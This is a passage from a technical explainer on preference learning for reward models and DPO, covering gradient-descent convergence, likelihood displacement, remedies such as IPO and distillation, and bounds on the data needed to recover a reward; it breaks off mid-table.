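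The corrections contain more information than the weights do. *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026) explains that the corrections sum to the total change in w, which stays bounded, so the average correction after T of them shrinks in proportion to 1/T. That average is the sum of the difference vectors, each weighted by its pair's share of the corrections, so the shares approach numbers that satisfy the second statement in Gordan's theorem. The pairs that keep causing corrections are the ones that contradict each other. In the example, each of the three pairs causes a third of the corrections.

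### Ten times more training for each nine

Reward models use gradient descent on the logistic loss instead. At each step, the weights move a short distance in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest:

w ← w + η × average of σ(−w·d) d

Here η is the step size, and σ(−w·d) is the model's predicted probability that the annotator would have chosen the other response. The perceptron adds d in full or not at all, while gradient descent adds it in proportion to that probability.

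For unanimous labels on a single pair with free scores, the whole path is easy to calculate. Each step raises A's score by ησ(−g) and lowers B's by the same amount, where g is the gap between them, so the gap grows by 2η/(1 + e^g). Treating the steps as continuous gives

g + e^g = 1 + 2ηt

after t steps from a tie. Once g is large, e^g dominates the left side, so g is roughly ln(2ηt). With a step size of 0.1, the training needed is:

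| Predicted chance that A is preferred | A's lead in reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | about 50 |
| 99% | 4.60 | about 510 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | about 5,020 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | about 50,030 |

Each additional nine in the predicted probability, such as going from 0.99 to 0.999, requires the gap to grow by about 2.3. But the probability the model gives the other response has fallen to a tenth, so each training step widens the gap by only a tenth as much. Four annotators who all agree produce exactly the same table as one, because the average loss is the same. The size of the gap therefore depends on how long training ran, not on how much evidence there was.

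### The largest-margin limit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended this logarithmic growth to every separable dataset. If the step size is small enough for the loss to fall at every step, then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a reward gap of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) is bounded for almost all datasets. Even in the exceptional ones, it grows no faster than log log t. Dividing ŵ by its length gives the unit vector with the largest margin. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles, and it settles on the same answer from any starting point.

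Gradient descent on the logistic loss favors a large margin because of how the loss falls off. When the gaps are large, each pair's effect on the weights is about e^(−gap), so a pair with a gap of 5 has nearly 150 times the effect of a pair with a gap of 10. As the weights grow, only the pairs with the smallest gaps still matter, and gradient descent keeps widening those gaps at the expense of the others. Developers call this tendency an implicit bias because it comes from the training method rather than from an explicit margin term in the loss.

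When each response in a ranking has its own free score, the rewards become equally spaced in the limit. If the labels consistently put A above B, B above C and C above D, the rewards approach the proportions 3, 1, −1 and −3, even if A is far better than B while B and C are nearly identical. Unanimous labels determine only the order, so the spacing comes from gradient descent. Extra labels hardly change it. Suppose 100 annotators prefer A to B, but only one compares B with C, and that one prefers B. The A–B gap becomes larger than the B–C gap by ln 100, or about 4.6. This difference stays constant while both gaps keep growing, so their ratio tends to 1.

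The direction converges slowly, though. For almost all datasets, its error shrinks as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues argue that this is why training can remain worthwhile after the model ranks every training pair correctly, and even while the loss on held-out data is rising. If the reward ranks a held-out pair wrongly, the loss on that pair increases as the weights grow, so the average held-out loss can rise even if the share of correct rankings stays the same or improves.

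The direction that gradient descent approaches can depend on the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, obtained the largest-margin direction for a broad family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of the gap, but not for losses with heavier tails. Ji and colleagues showed that, with the same data, a loss that falls as a power of the gap can lead to a direction with a poor margin. They also connected gradient descent to explicit penalties. If we minimize the loss subject to a bound on the length of w and gradually relax the bound, the solutions approach the same direction as gradient descent, provided that either settles on one. A developer who adds a very weak penalty to keep the rewards finite therefore gets nearly the largest-margin ranking.

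### Overlapping data

If the labels overlap, gradient descent with small steps converges to the single finite minimum from any starting point. It also converges quickly near the minimum. For the pair with three labels for A and one for B, a step of size 0.1 near the minimum removes 3.75% of the remaining error, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about 60 more steps. With unanimous labels, each extra nine in the predicted probability multiplied the total number of steps by ten.

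Convergence is slower when the contradiction is weaker. With 999 labels for A and one for B, the minimum is finite, at a gap of 6.9, but each additional correct decimal place takes about 11,500 steps because the loss is nearly flat there. A developer who stops early could not tell such a dataset from a unanimous one by watching the rewards grow.

### Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for mixed data

Large datasets with many features can easily fall between these cases, with some labels that contradict each other and others that nothing contradicts. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, showed that gradient descent treats the two kinds of labels separately. A pair belongs to the separable part of the dataset if some weight vector ranks it correctly and ranks no other pair wrongly, though it may tie some of them. The remaining pairs form the overlapping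 part. Every dataset has exactly one such division.

Let S be the space that the overlapping difference vectors span. Within S, the overlapping labels have a unique best fit, v̄. At right angles to S, the separable pairs have a unique largest-margin direction, ū. Gradient descent approaches the line

v̄ + r ū, with r growing without limit

so the weights settle at a finite value in some directions and keep growing in another. For difference vectors of length at most 1 and a start at zero, Ji and Telgarsky proved these rates, leaving out constants that depend on the data:

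| Quantity after t steps | Step size | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above its lowest possible value | constant, at most 1 | (ln t)²/t |
| Loss above its lowest possible value | 1/√(j+1) at step j | (ln t)²/√t |
| Squared distance from v̄ within S | 1/√(j+1) at step j | (ln t)²/√t |
| Length of w outside S | 1/√(j+1) at step j | grows as ln t |
| Squared error in the direction of w | 1/√(j+1) at step j | ln ln t/ln t |

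The four-response example from the previous section is a mixed dataset. The three labels against D form the separable part, and the loop among A, B and C forms the overlapping part. The best fit v̄ ties A, B and C, and the direction ū is proportional to (1, 1, 1, −3).

Starting from zero, A, B and C remain tied throughout, and their lead over D follows the same kind of equation as the single pair, g + e^g = 1 + 2ηt/3. With a constant step size of 0.1:

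| Steps | Lead of A, B and C over D | Predicted chance that each beats D | Total loss above 3 ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.15 | 98.5% | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 6.49 | 99.85% | 0.0045 |
| 100,000 | 8.80 | 99.985% | 0.00045 |

Gradient descent thus reaches the fitted probabilities that Butler and Whelan's procedure reads off the win graph, but only in the limit.

A second "A over B" label would unbalance the loop. The best fit would then put A at 0.42, C at 0 and B at −0.42, and the differences between them would stay fixed as D's score kept falling. Their share of the total length of w would shrink to zero, so A, B and C would still be tied in the limiting direction. For mixed data, the direction alone doesn't determine the ranking, because the order of the responses people disagree about is in the finite part of w.

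### Larger steps

The results so far use small or shrinking steps, while deep learning often uses steps large enough to make the loss go up and down during training. Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* that on separable data, gradient descent still converges in direction to the largest-margin solution at any constant step size, although the loss may oscillate at first.

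*From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* (Tyurin, 2024) explains why gradient descent still separates the data when the steps are large. A very large step size η makes the weights very large too, so the factor σ(−w·d) is close to 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and close to 0 for a correctly ranked one. Gradient descent then becomes a batch perceptron, which updates on all the wrongly ranked pairs at once. For almost all separable datasets of N pairs, the batch perceptron separates the data within N(R/γ)² steps, which is 7,425 for a ranking of ten responses with all 45 pairs labelled. In Tyurin's experiments on image datasets, the step sizes that reached perfect accuracy soonest also had the highest losses along the way, so the loss was a poor measure of how much training remained.

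Two papers from October 2026 turn this into guarantees about the loss. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that a constant step size of 1/ε brings the loss down to ε within a number of steps proportional to a power of ln(1/ε). Earlier work needed about 1/√ε steps. The power depends on the margin and on how many independent directions the data span. For the ranking of ten responses, the power is 37, so the bound is far too large to predict the length of a real training run. Musat and Boumal (2026) proved in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* that, for a given dataset, a fixed number of steps reaches any target loss if the step size is large enough.

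For a single unanimous pair, one step of size 10 from a tie produces a gap of 10 and a predicted probability of 99.995%. The low loss is mostly a matter of scale, since multiplying the scores of any correct ranking by a large enough number makes the loss tiny. The ranking reached in Musat and Boumal's fixed number of steps is the perceptron's, which need not have a large margin. Training still converges to the largest-margin direction only in the long run.

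Developers can also start with small steps and enlarge them as the loss falls. Axiotis and Sviridenko (2023), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data*, make each step inversely proportional to the current loss, which cancels the slowdown caused by the shrinking gradient. On the unanimous pair, with an initial multiplier of 0.1, each further nine of confidence would then take about 12 more steps, however confident the model already is. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) obtains similarly fast convergence by increasing the steps on a schedule fixed in advance. Developers can therefore avoid the tenfold increase in the number of steps for each further nine, which results from keeping the step size constant. For the closely related exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues showed that enlarging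 the steps also makes the direction converge faster, improving the error in the margin after t steps from 1/log t to log t/√t.

Contradictory labels remove this freedom because they make the minimum finite, and steps that are too long keep jumping over it. Gradient descent can settle at the minimum only if η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss there. For the pair whose labels split three to one, that limit is 5.3, and any smaller step size works from any starting point. In general, though, staying below the limit does not guarantee convergence. Meng and colleagues constructed non-separable datasets on which gradient descent cycles forever at step sizes below it. In one of them, with 5,000 features and every example of equal length, the weights repeat every 13 steps. That dataset is very lopsided, and real labels may never behave this way. A penalty on large weights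 makes the minimum finite even for separable data, and Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) found in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* that suitably large steps still speed up training in that case.

### Adam and deep networks

Many developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which adapts the step size separately for each weight. Soudry and colleagues point out that this changes the implicit bias. In the example of the professor's email, the label for the polite reply has the difference vector (1, 0.25), where the first number is for the apology and the second is for length in hundreds of words. Every gradient descent step is a multiple of this vector, so the weight on apologies is always four times the weight on length. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. The length gradient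 is always a quarter of the apology gradient, so the division cancels the difference, and the two weights grow equally as long as the gradients are much larger than the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, so it increases only the weight on apologies.

All three rewards fit the annotator's label, but they rank some new pairs differently because different optimizers produced them. Suppose one reply apologizes and another doesn't but is 200 words longer. Gradient descent's reward is higher for the apology (1 to 0.5), and so is coordinate descent's. Adam's reward is higher for the longer reply (2 to 1).

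Deep networks weaken the guarantees further. If a developer trains only the final layer of a reward model and freezes everything below it, the theorems for fixed features apply exactly. If the features change too, the loss is no longer convex, and the difference vectors move during training. Nacson and colleagues proved that networks of several linear layers still reach the largest-margin direction, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the directions of the weights and gradients converge, but such networks compute only a weighted sum of their inputs. Ji and colleagues also mention work on the implicit bias of homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Ordinary language models don't have this property. For a whole reward model trained with Adam, the largest-margin result is only a reasonable guess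 at roughly what happens.

### Wrong labels, poor limits and new prompts

The convergence theorems are not evidence that the labels are right, because they apply just as well when every label in a separable dataset is reversed. Reversing the labels turns each d into −d, so the data remain separable with the same margin. Starting from zero, the perceptron makes the same number of corrections, and gradient descent follows the mirror image of its original path. Both end up ranking every response that people rejected above the one they preferred.

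A few wrong labels can distort the reward that training approaches in the limit. Suppose that in 999 pairs of equal length the annotators choose the reply that apologizes, which gives the difference vector (1, 0) each time. The shortest weight vector with gaps of at least 1 is then (1, 0), which gives length no weight. In one more pair, a careless annotator chooses the reply that doesn't apologize and is 25 words longer, which gives (−1, 0.25). The data are still separable, but only by a reward that weights length heavily. The shortest weight vector is now (1, 8), so in the limit a hundred extra words count for eight times as much as an apology.

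Gradient descent converges slowly here. With a step size of 0.1, the weights after 10,000 steps are about 6.4 on apologies and 0.25 on length, and the reward still contradicts the careless label. The reward fits that label only after about 1.4 million steps. Stopping early gives a better reward here than converging would, though in another dataset the rare label might be the only one that shows what people want. The perceptron, which makes a full-size update after every mistake, would fit the careless label after at most 69 updates.

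The theorems also guarantee nothing about prompts outside the dataset. If labels chosen by coin tosses happen to be separable, the perceptron still stops after finitely many corrections and gradient descent still converges to the largest-margin reward, but the learned reward will predict new coin-toss labels correctly only half the time on average.

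## What happens when a language model can fit every label?

Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one label per pair. Such a dataset is always separable if each response can have its own score. A real network computes its scores from shared parameters, but Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that large models come close to this case because their billions of parameters far outnumber the labels. This is a reasonable expectation about large networks rather than a theorem, but it implies that the DPO loss typically has no minimum at finite scores, even when the population that supplied the labels is divided. In practice, training often stops before the model has fitted every label.

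If 80% of a population prefers A to B, A's lead should be ln 4, about 1.39. With a single label, there is an 80% chance that training widens A's lead without limit and a 20% chance that it widens B's lead without limit.

### Why the KL penalty stops restraining the model

If A's implicit reward exceeds B's by g, DPO has multiplied the odds of A against B by e^(g/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when every annotator prefers A, the loss is lowest when g is infinite. The odds are then infinite too, whatever the value of β, so the model that minimizes the loss never produces B.

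The table gives the factor by which the odds have changed at three points on the way to that limit:

| Predicted chance that A is preferred | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 9 | 3.5 billion |
| 99% | 1.6 | 99 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 99.99% | 2.5 | 9,999 | 10^40 |

A large β keeps the model near its starting point for longer, but it doesn't change the result that training approaches. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a toy model on three responses with a consistent ranking, starting from equal probabilities. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO had given practically all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. Plain gradient descent would have slowed as the gradients shrank, but Adam slows much less because it rescales its steps.

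Conversely, DPO sends the probability of a response that never wins to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive but much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once. More labels per pair would make this problem rarer, although DPO also has errors that persist with unlimited data.

A separate reward model trained on the same labels has no finite target either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids the problem in practice because developers leave the reward model underfitted. If the reward model's training stops when A's lead is 2.20, reinforcement learning with β = 1 makes A's odds 9 times higher. If training continues until the lead is 9.21, the same β makes them 10,000 times higher. The protection therefore depends on stopping the reward model's training early enough or regularizing it,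 because reinforcement learning carries an overfitted reward model's exaggerated lead over to the language model.

### Perfect solutions that almost never give the preferred response

The DPO loss depends only on how the odds between the two responses have changed, so it places no floor under the probability of the preferred one. Suppose the starting model gives each response a probability of 1%, and β = 1:

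| Preferred response | Rejected response | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.010 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 0.010 |
| 0.01% | 0.00001% | 99.99% | 0.001 |

The model in the last row has the lowest loss, but it gives the preferred response only a hundredth of its original probability. Nearly all of its output is text that annotators never compared.

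Fisch and colleagues prove the general version for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. A model then minimizes the DPO loss if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses approaches zero and every preferred response has a probability above zero, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset, no matter how bad they are.

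The theorem describes what the loss allows, not necessarily what training produces. If each response's score could change independently, a DPO step on a pair would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely. It can become less likely only when responses share parameters, as they do in any real language model.

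To show how, Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently. For example, the vocabulary could have four words that start out equally likely, with "very sorry professor" as the preferred response and "very busy professor" as the rejected one. DPO can widen the gap between their probabilities only by making "sorry" more likely and "busy" less likely. The preferred response starts with a probability of 1.6%, which rises slightly at first. By the time this response is 400 times as likely as the rejected one, its probability has fallen to 0.19%, and that of "sorry sorry sorry" has reached 75%. In general, DPO in this model moves probability towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the preferred response. This shift is fastest when the two responses are similar.

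### Likelihood displacement

Real language models show a milder form of the same pattern. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but makes the preferred responses less likely on average. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

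Researchers had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability during training to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues excluded the last two by training on one prompt at a time with one-word responses. The prompts came from Anthropic's Persona dataset, in which the model says whether it agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. Training to prefer "Yes" to "No" also made "Yes" much less likely, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as "yes".

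A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its hidden state with a vector for that word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The difference is (1, 1), and adding it to the hidden state lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 2. "No" gains on "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" gains on both because the subtraction cancelled much of the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

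For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the similarity score H₊·H₋ − |H₊|², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answer the same prompts and GPT-4 judges the answers. They grouped pairs by score, with 512 pairs in each group, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of words that differed between the responses did not predict displacement.

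Their most worrying result came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as preferable. The model already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO instead cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Filtering the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate good responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

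*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a related "squeezing effect", in which DPO shifts probability from most responses to the one that was already most likely. This can harm performance on tasks where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

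### Which preferences the model learns first

Before a model fits every label, it usually fits some kinds of preference much better than others. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on personas from the Persona dataset. Each persona has 500 statements that match it, for which the preferred response is "Yes", and 500 that don't, for which it is "No". They measured how far apart the two groups of statements were in the model's hidden states before training and called this distance preference distinguishability.

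Across five personas, the loss fell faster when the groups were further apart. This held when training only the final layer, when training the whole network for one pass through the data, and when repeating the experiment on Mistral-7B. For the final layer, there is also a proof that the weights can change faster when the groups are further apart. If the groups are tight enough, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" is guaranteed to improve at a rate proportional to the distance between them.

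Training on several personas together puts the harder ones at a disadvantage. The first DPO step follows the average of the personas' difference vectors, which run from the mean of each persona's "No" group to the mean of its "Yes" group. If two personas have difference vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (2, 0.5), and its dot products with the two vectors are 8 and 0.5. The step therefore improves the first persona's scores 16 times as much, although its groups are only 4 times as far apart. Im and Li saw the same effect in full training runs and warn that the personas that are easiest to distinguish may not be the ones people consider important. They also found that DPO pushes the groups further apart, so a trained model learns reversed labels faster than the original model does.

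### Remedies and the finite lead each one creates

The right lead for a pair depends on how often people would disagree about it, and one label cannot reveal that. Any remedy that makes the lead finite therefore relies on an assumption about disagreement. The leads below are in units of implicit reward, for a pair with a single label:

| Remedy | Lead | Assumption about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
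| IPO | 0.5 | None, but certainty has limited value |
| Label smoothing at 10% | 2.20 | One label in ten is reversed on every pair |
| Penalty of 0.023 × lead² | 2.20 | Very large leads are rare |
| Stopping after 50 steps of size 0.1 | 2.20 | None; the lead depends on learning speed |
| Distillation | The reward model's | The reward model has estimated it correctly |

**IPO.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

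IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. The target is a 148-fold change when β = 0.1 and a 5% change when β = 10, so the KL penalty again limits how far training moves the model. The target is finite because IPO maximizes the average probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO in effect maximizes log-odds, which have no upper limit. If 80% of people prefer A, IPO's target with unlimited labels is h = 0.3/β. With a single label for A, the target is 0.5/β, which is two thirds too high, whereas DPO's would be infinite.

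The squared loss also penalizes leads larger than the target, and Fisch and colleagues point out an odd consequence. With only the labels that A beats B and B beats C, IPO gives A twice the target lead over C. Adding the consistent label that A beats C reduces that lead to four thirds of the target. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, since it constrains only the difference between two responses. Razin and colleagues found displacement with both IPO and DPO.

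**Label smoothing.** This method trains on each label as if it had some chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g)

The smoothed loss is lowest where σ(g) = 1 − ε, so with 10% smoothing the lead is ln 9, about 2.20, as if one labeller in ten had dissented. That is too large for a pair on which 40% would dissent, where the lead should be 0.41, and too small for a pair on which nobody would, since even a hundred unanimous labels still give 2.20. If the labels already contain disagreement, smoothing counts it twice, so three labels out of four for A give a lead of 0.85 instead of 1.10. A finite lead can also change behavior greatly, because with β = 0.1 a lead of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 3.5 billion.

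A penalty proportional to the squared reward lead lets the lead grow with the number of agreeing labels. If the penalty is strong enough to hold the lead to 2.20 for one label, ten unanimous labels raise it to 3.99, provided the penalty applies once per pair and not once per label. The penalty encodes an assumption about how large reward gaps usually are, which enough labels can override. Fisch and colleagues instead penalize the language model for lowering the probability of responses that the starting model would give. In a simplified analysis that holds the preferred response's probability fixed, the lead is then ln(β/γ − 1), where γ is the strength of the penalty. When γ is a tenth of β, the lead is again ln 9, or about 2.20. Unlike smoothing, this penalty also discourages the model from driving the probabilities of both responses toward zero.

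**Early stopping.** The lead of 2.20 after 50 steps is for a single unanimous pair with free scores, but a real model learns different pairs at different speeds. Im and Li's results imply that stopping early leaves the largest leads on the preferences easiest to distinguish, whether or not people agree about them. Fisch and colleagues add that similar pairs can degrade before the model has fitted the distinct ones, so no stopping time suits both.

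**Distillation from a reward model.** Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then use a squared loss to train the language model so that its implicit reward gap between two responses matches the reward model's gap. These target gaps are finite, and the method can also use unlabelled pairs. If the pairs cover every possible response, this gives the same result as exact reinforcement learning on that reward. A reward model can estimate disagreement about one pair from labels on similar pairs, but not if it has been trained until it fits every label with near-certainty.

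One test of distillation used summaries of Reddit posts, with an "oracle" reward model providing the labels and evaluating the results. The longer summary was preferred 61% of the time in the original data, and the training sets varied this share from 20% to 80%. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO when longer summaries were preferred at most half the time. The most robust version used five reward models trained on data with different length biases. Its advantage was small on a dataset of helpful conversations without an artificial bias, where it beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%.

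### How far the failures occur in practice

The clearest recent measurements come from Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries with β = 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's. A score of 50% means no improvement:

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
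|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After one pass, DPO was at least as good as the alternatives and scored about the same on two general benchmarks. After four passes, it was much worse than no preference training. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. Displacement had therefore already begun in the first pass, when DPO still performed well.

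χPO and SquaredPO replace the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the starting model. Pipano and colleagues trace part of DPO's problem to the fact that its loss contains only labelled responses. They show that the same loss also arises from a penalty that sums t log t over those responses alone, where t is a response's probability divided by its starting probability. That expression is smallest at t = 1/e, not at t = 1. Under this penalty, the best model gives each labelled response at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some unlabelled response has at least as high a reward. SquaredPO uses (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1. Only 4.21% of the responses that fell in the first pass then kept falling. But SquaredPO never got more than about one point above the starting model, so in this experiment it mainly prevented damage. The main comparison covers one model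 and one dataset, and the training changed only small matrices added to the network.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on held-out test data as well as on the training examples. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training the model to imitate the preferred responses during DPO largely prevented displacement, and the likelihood of those responses had hardly fallen by the end of training. The model still got worse at tasks that the preference data did not target.

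Unbounded leads also cause trouble when developers use them as training targets. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used labels saying which of two preferences was stronger, and trained the model to give the stronger one a larger lead than it currently gave the weaker one. The loss fluctuated and could explode until they capped the leads. With the cap, they compared two ways of choosing training pairs for Llama-3.2-3B. Representing every preference equally gave the best accuracy on held-out labels, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. Random sampling, which gave strong preferences more weight, led to lower accuracy but better writing. A model can therefore rank more pairs correctly and still write worse responses, if it improves on pairs where the difference hardly matters and gets worse on pairs where it matters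 a lot.

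## How much data does it take to recover a reward that exists?

Suppose a true reward function exists and generated every label through the Bradley-Terry model. The remaining statistical problem is how many labels a learner needs to find the function.

"Learnable" has two meanings here. Recovery means that with enough labels the learned reward gets close to the true one. Prediction means that the learned reward ranks new pairs almost as accurately as any reward function in the class. Prediction often takes far fewer labels. If 75% of a population prefers A to B, A's true lead in reward is 1.10. A majority of 25 random annotators will favor A 99.7% of the time, but the lead estimated from their labels has a standard error (the typical size of the error from random sampling) of 0.46. Cutting that to 0.046 takes 2,500 labels. When a language model trains against the reward with β = 0.1, an error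 of 0.46 in the lead changes the odds of A against B by a factor of about 100.

### The bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the recovery error for a reward w·φ with fixed features. Let w* be the true weights and ŵ the weights that make the labels most probable, among all weights up to some maximum length. With probability at least 1 − δ,

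√(average of ((ŵ − w*)·d)² over the labelled pairs) ≤ C √((k + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N))

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gap, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. The right side has five terms:

| Term | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labels | Halving the error takes four times as many |
| k | Number of features | Twice the features need about twice the labels |
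| δ | Chance that the bound fails | Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% costs as much as 2.3 extra features |
| γ | Slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the class allows | Raising that gap from 2 to 5 takes 250 times as many labels |
| C | An unspecified constant | Rules out exact label counts |

The γ term is large because annotators rarely choose the worse response when the true gap is wide, and only those choices show how wide it is. The paper's formula for pairs seems to understate this term slightly. It uses half the largest gap the stated limits allow, while the matching theorem for rankings uses the full gap.

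### Coverage and pessimism

An estimated reward can have a small average error over the labelled pairs and still be far off on other pairs. Suppose the true reward puts a weight of 1.0 on an apology and 0 on each hundred words of length. Annotators label 9,900 pairs that differ only in the apology and 100 pairs that differ only by 100 words. The standard error is 0.023 for the apology weight and 0.20 for the length weight, and the average error over the labelled pairs is 0.03. But when one response is 1,000 words longer than the other, the error in the length weight is multiplied by ten, so the estimated reward gap can easily be wrong by 2.

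Optimization makes this worse because it favors the responses with the highest estimated reward. If the estimated length weight is one standard error too high, at 0.20, then 1,000 extra words add 2.0 to the estimated reward, while an apology adds 1.0. The language model learns to write longer responses, which are further from the ones annotators compared. Zhu and colleagues connect this to 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward rose and then fell as training against a learned reward continued.

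More data doesn't help if it all covers the same comparisons. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the response with the highest estimated reward is worse than the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels there are. A simpler example with three responses shows why. Suppose A has a true reward of 1, B and C have true rewards of 0, and all the labels compare A with B except one, which compares A with C. C wins that one comparison 27% of the time, and the fit then gives C the highest score the class allows. A model that picks the response with the highest score then picks C and loses 1 unit of reward, so the average loss stays near 0.27 even with a billion labels on A and B.

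Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate, which gives each response the lowest reward consistent with the error bound. For a single prompt, this is

ŵ·(φ − v) − f × √((φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v))

Here v is the feature vector of a reference response, f is the error bound, and Σ is the average of ddᵀ over the labelled pairs, which measures how well those pairs cover each direction. The small constant λ keeps the penalty finite in directions that nobody compared. If the penalty is two standard errors, the apology's lead falls from 1.0 to 0.95, and the lead of the 1,000 extra words falls from 2.0 to −2.0. The choice of v matters because only differences between responses are learnable. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

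With this estimate, the loss in the four-response case shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In general, the guarantee requires only that the comparisons cover the best responses. If they don't, the chosen responses are still nearly as good as any alternative that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√N rate by more than a constant factor.

Nobody can compute the penalty exactly for a whole neural network. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a justification for the KL penalty, which also discourages unfamiliar responses. But the two penalties match only loosely, because the KL penalty measures distance from the starting model rather than from the comparisons. For example, a starting model may often write long responses that annotators never compared with short ones. A more direct remedy is to collect labels where coverage is worst, in this case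 by comparing more long responses with short ones.

### Free scores and electrical resistance

When every response has its own free score, coverage depends on which responses annotators compared with which. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved in October 2026 that for n responses, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

error in the gap between i and j ≤ √(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂

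Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between responses i and j. To calculate it, we replace every label with a one-ohm resistor joining the two responses it compares, then find the resistance of the whole circuit between i and j. This works because sampling variances combine as resistances do. If we estimate A's lead over C by adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C, the variances add, like resistors in series. Separate chains of comparisons between the same two responses reduce the variance, like resistors in parallel. When the true rewards are nearly equal, the standard error of the estimated reward gap between i and j is about 2√Rᵢⱼ.

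Two designs with the same number of labels can differ greatly in how accurately they recover the reward. For example, annotators might compare each response only with its neighbors (a chain) or compare every pair equally often (a full design).

| Responses and labels | Gap | Resistance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
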